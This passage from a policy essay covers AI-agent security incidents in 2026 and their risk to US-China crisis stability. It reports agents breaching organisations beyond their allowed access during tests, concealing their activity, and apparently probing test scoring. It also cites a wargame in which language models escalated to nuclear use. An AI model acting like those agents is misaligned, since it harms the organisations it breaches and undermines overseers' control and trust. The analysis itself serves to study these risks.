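The largest incident took place between 11 and 13 July, when agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Nearly 700 agents took part during what was meant to be a safety exercise, and they tried to conceal their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended,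 that its agents were the likely attackers.

Hugging Face would have found it very hard to guess the agents' apparent motive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said this happened during internal training and evaluation, and that it had found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia announced the breach only after the Hugging Face attack, so the public learned of it at least several weeks after it happened.

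Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the Anadolu Agency reported that month. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems about three months after they began.

These companies acknowledged that their own models were responsible, and the governments involved were not at war with each other. Suppose instead that the victim of the July attack had been a Chinese ministry during a war over Taiwan. Its staff would have seen hundreds of agents working together from an American company's systems and covering their tracks, and would probably have concluded that Washington had ordered a campaign. For a week, even an honest American government could not have corrected them.

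The Medicare breach would have looked more like spying, since health statistics could help an enemy estimate casualties or the number of free hospital beds. A ministry might well ignore it, because states at war expect to be spied on. The Anthropic breaches would be harder to dismiss as a single mistake, because they hit three organisations and the tests behind them went back months.

Any of these incidents would matter more if it crossed a limit that both sides had been observing, such as a ban on agents that spread by themselves. An agent that reached a nuclear command network would be dangerous even without such a limit, because the victim might think the enemy was preparing to disable its weapons.

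### How a victim might misjudge the cause

A series of American computer failures in November 2026 showed how hard it can be to rule out an attack. Microsoft's email, air traffic systems, a large bank and the National Security Agency's classified network all had problems within six days. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights on one of those days, and quotes the Homeland Security secretary as claiming "98% certainty" that there had been no cyberattack.

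Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the failures were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, still asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge that conclusion. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told the Los Angeles Times in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that a common cause seemed very unlikely but that nobody could rule it out.

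American officials were examining their own country's systems in peacetime and still could not convince everyone. The same six days of failures during a war would look very much like an attack. Unnamed sources quoted by The Vanguard USA linked most of the failures to a rush to fix software flaws with AI. If they were right, a state that hurried to protect itself from enemy agents could cause failures itself and then blame the enemy.

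A third party could also provoke a conflict between two states, which strategists call catalytic war. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence autonomy and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* recounts a 2016 case in which a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel that Pakistan had them too. A real intrusion by a criminal group's AI agent would be harder to disprove than a false article.

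### Companies that governments do not fully control

Private companies built the agents in all these incidents. OpenAI could not have told the White House that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until it knew this itself. The technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other reliably, both would need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

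A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports normally go to a state office rather than to the officials who would speak to Beijing. The law was not designed for war, when an enemy might retaliate within hours.

International law generally holds a state responsible for a private group's act only if the state directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. In 1980 the International Court of Justice applied this rule to the Iranian students who had seized the American embassy in Tehran. It ruled that the initial seizure was not Iran's act, but that the occupation became Iran's act after the country's leaders approved it. If a company's agent broke into an enemy network, the company's government would therefore need to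 disown the intrusion quickly and stop it.

The enemy might not accept the distinction between breaches a government ordered and those it did not. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times. After such a statement, Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that an American laboratory's agent had nothing to do with the state.

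Americans would probably be just as suspicious of a Chinese company. Nonzero quotes Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, on the July attack: "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare." But a model's country of origin may be weak evidence of who is using it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, because the safeguards on American models blocked the work. Anyone can download an open model, so a Chinese one could attack an American ministry without China's involvement.

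In a war, either government could take over its laboratories or put officials inside them. It would then learn about accidents sooner and could stop dangerous tests. It would also find it much harder to claim that a company had acted alone.

### AI in the decision to respond

A government might also use AI to judge a breach and recommend a response. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future confrontation in Asia. The human players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve. The speed of those systems also led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game with imagined machines cannot show how often such escalation would happen. But it identifies a problem for restraint, because a state that gives its weapons more autonomy as a threat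 also makes an accident more likely and harder to explain.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The action could differ from the signal, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

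Payne ran 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. New Scientist reported that accidents, in which an action went further than the model intended, occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained when a game had no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. This resembles the repeated game, in which restraint fails once both sides know which round is last.

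The models had no experience of real destruction, and Payne's list of options and scenarios may have encouraged them to escalate. Three models playing each other repeatedly are also a very small sample, and later models may behave differently. The results are a good reason not to let such a model decide how to answer an ambiguous breach, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a government using AI advice would be to start a nuclear war.

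Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of unofficial talks between experts, convened by Brookings and Tsinghua University, laid the groundwork for the 2024 American and Chinese position on nuclear use. That position would not stop either government from relying on a machine to judge whether an intrusion was deliberate.

### The alert channel between Washington and Beijing

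christian.r (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, proposed a direct line for AI emergencies more than two years before the two governments agreed on one. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, both announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that Washington wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI".

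The visit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. In November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes reported that the channel's staffing and scope were still undefined and that public statements did not cover what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's argument that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Experts suggested some possible rules to VOA. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thought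 news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

At Shenzhen, the leaders reached the loose understanding Bessent described on human involvement in military decisions. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not explain what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

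The link to trade talks may be a weakness in wartime. Commerce and treasury officials could lose contact when trade stopped, and neither government has publicly named a military office to take over. China has also cut off or refused military contact during disputes. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several military talks with the United States. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

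### Whether the enemy would believe a warning

Even if someone answered, an enemy would have to decide whether "it was an accident" was true. Let q be the chance, before any message, that the other government ordered the breach. Let m be the chance that a government which had ordered it would claim that it was an accident. If an innocent government always sends the message, then after receiving it the victim should put the chance of an accident at

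(1−q) / ((1−q) + qm).

Suppose the victim is initially 80 percent sure that the enemy ordered the breach. If a guilty government would always claim an accident, the claim changes nothing, and the chance of an accident stays at 20 percent. If a guilty government would make the claim only one time in ten, the chance rises to 71 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the claim is persuasive only if a guilty government would be unlikely to make it.

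An early warning could help convince the victim that a government did not order an attack. A government that had ordered a secret attack would rarely reveal it before the victim noticed, because the victim could then stop it. But those responsible may not know in time to give a warning, as in July, when Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. An explanation after discovery is much less convincing, since a guilty government would give the same one.

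A late explanation would be more credible if the state also gave something up, such as by shutting down the system or handing over records of what it had done. In 1950 the United States disciplined the pilots who had attacked a Soviet airfield by mistake. But records of an AI system's behaviour could reveal how capable it was and which weaknesses it had found. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

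The victim would also have to consider whether a warning was a trick. A real warning might urge it to disconnect certain computers at once, but an enemy could send the same message to make it switch off its own radar or communications. Commanders might therefore refuse to act on a true warning. If the two sides had exchanged accurate warnings about smaller incidents in peacetime, they would have some basis for judging one in war.

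### The case that accidents could help

An accident could also strengthen restraint by giving both sides the same evidence of danger. A government can't prove through speeches that it fears losing control of AI, but if an escaped system damaged both countries, each could see that the other had reason to be afraid. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a similar effect. The following year the superpowers set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

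The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Washington and Beijing agreed on the emergency channel about two months after the Hugging Face attack. In November, Trump, who had resisted regulation, said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", KJZZ reports. The timing does not prove that the incidents changed his mind, since the two governments had begun discussing the channel in the spring. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses Hugging Face's reliance on a Chinese model to argue that treating every AI connection between the two countries as zero-sum could harm American security.

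But governments can learn the wrong lesson from an accident. If an American agent escaped, Chinese leaders might decide that only American engineers were careless, and raise their estimate of America's risk but not of China's. A series of breaches that did little lasting damage could also persuade both governments that they could survive losing control, which would lower L in the model and make pushing ahead more attractive.

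Accidents during wars have done less to encourage restraint than the Cuban missile crisis did. The Allies hid the release of mustard gas at Bari in 1943, and a country at war whose AI escaped would have similar reasons for secrecy. Its enemy might never learn of the accident, in which case it could not frighten both sides into restraint.
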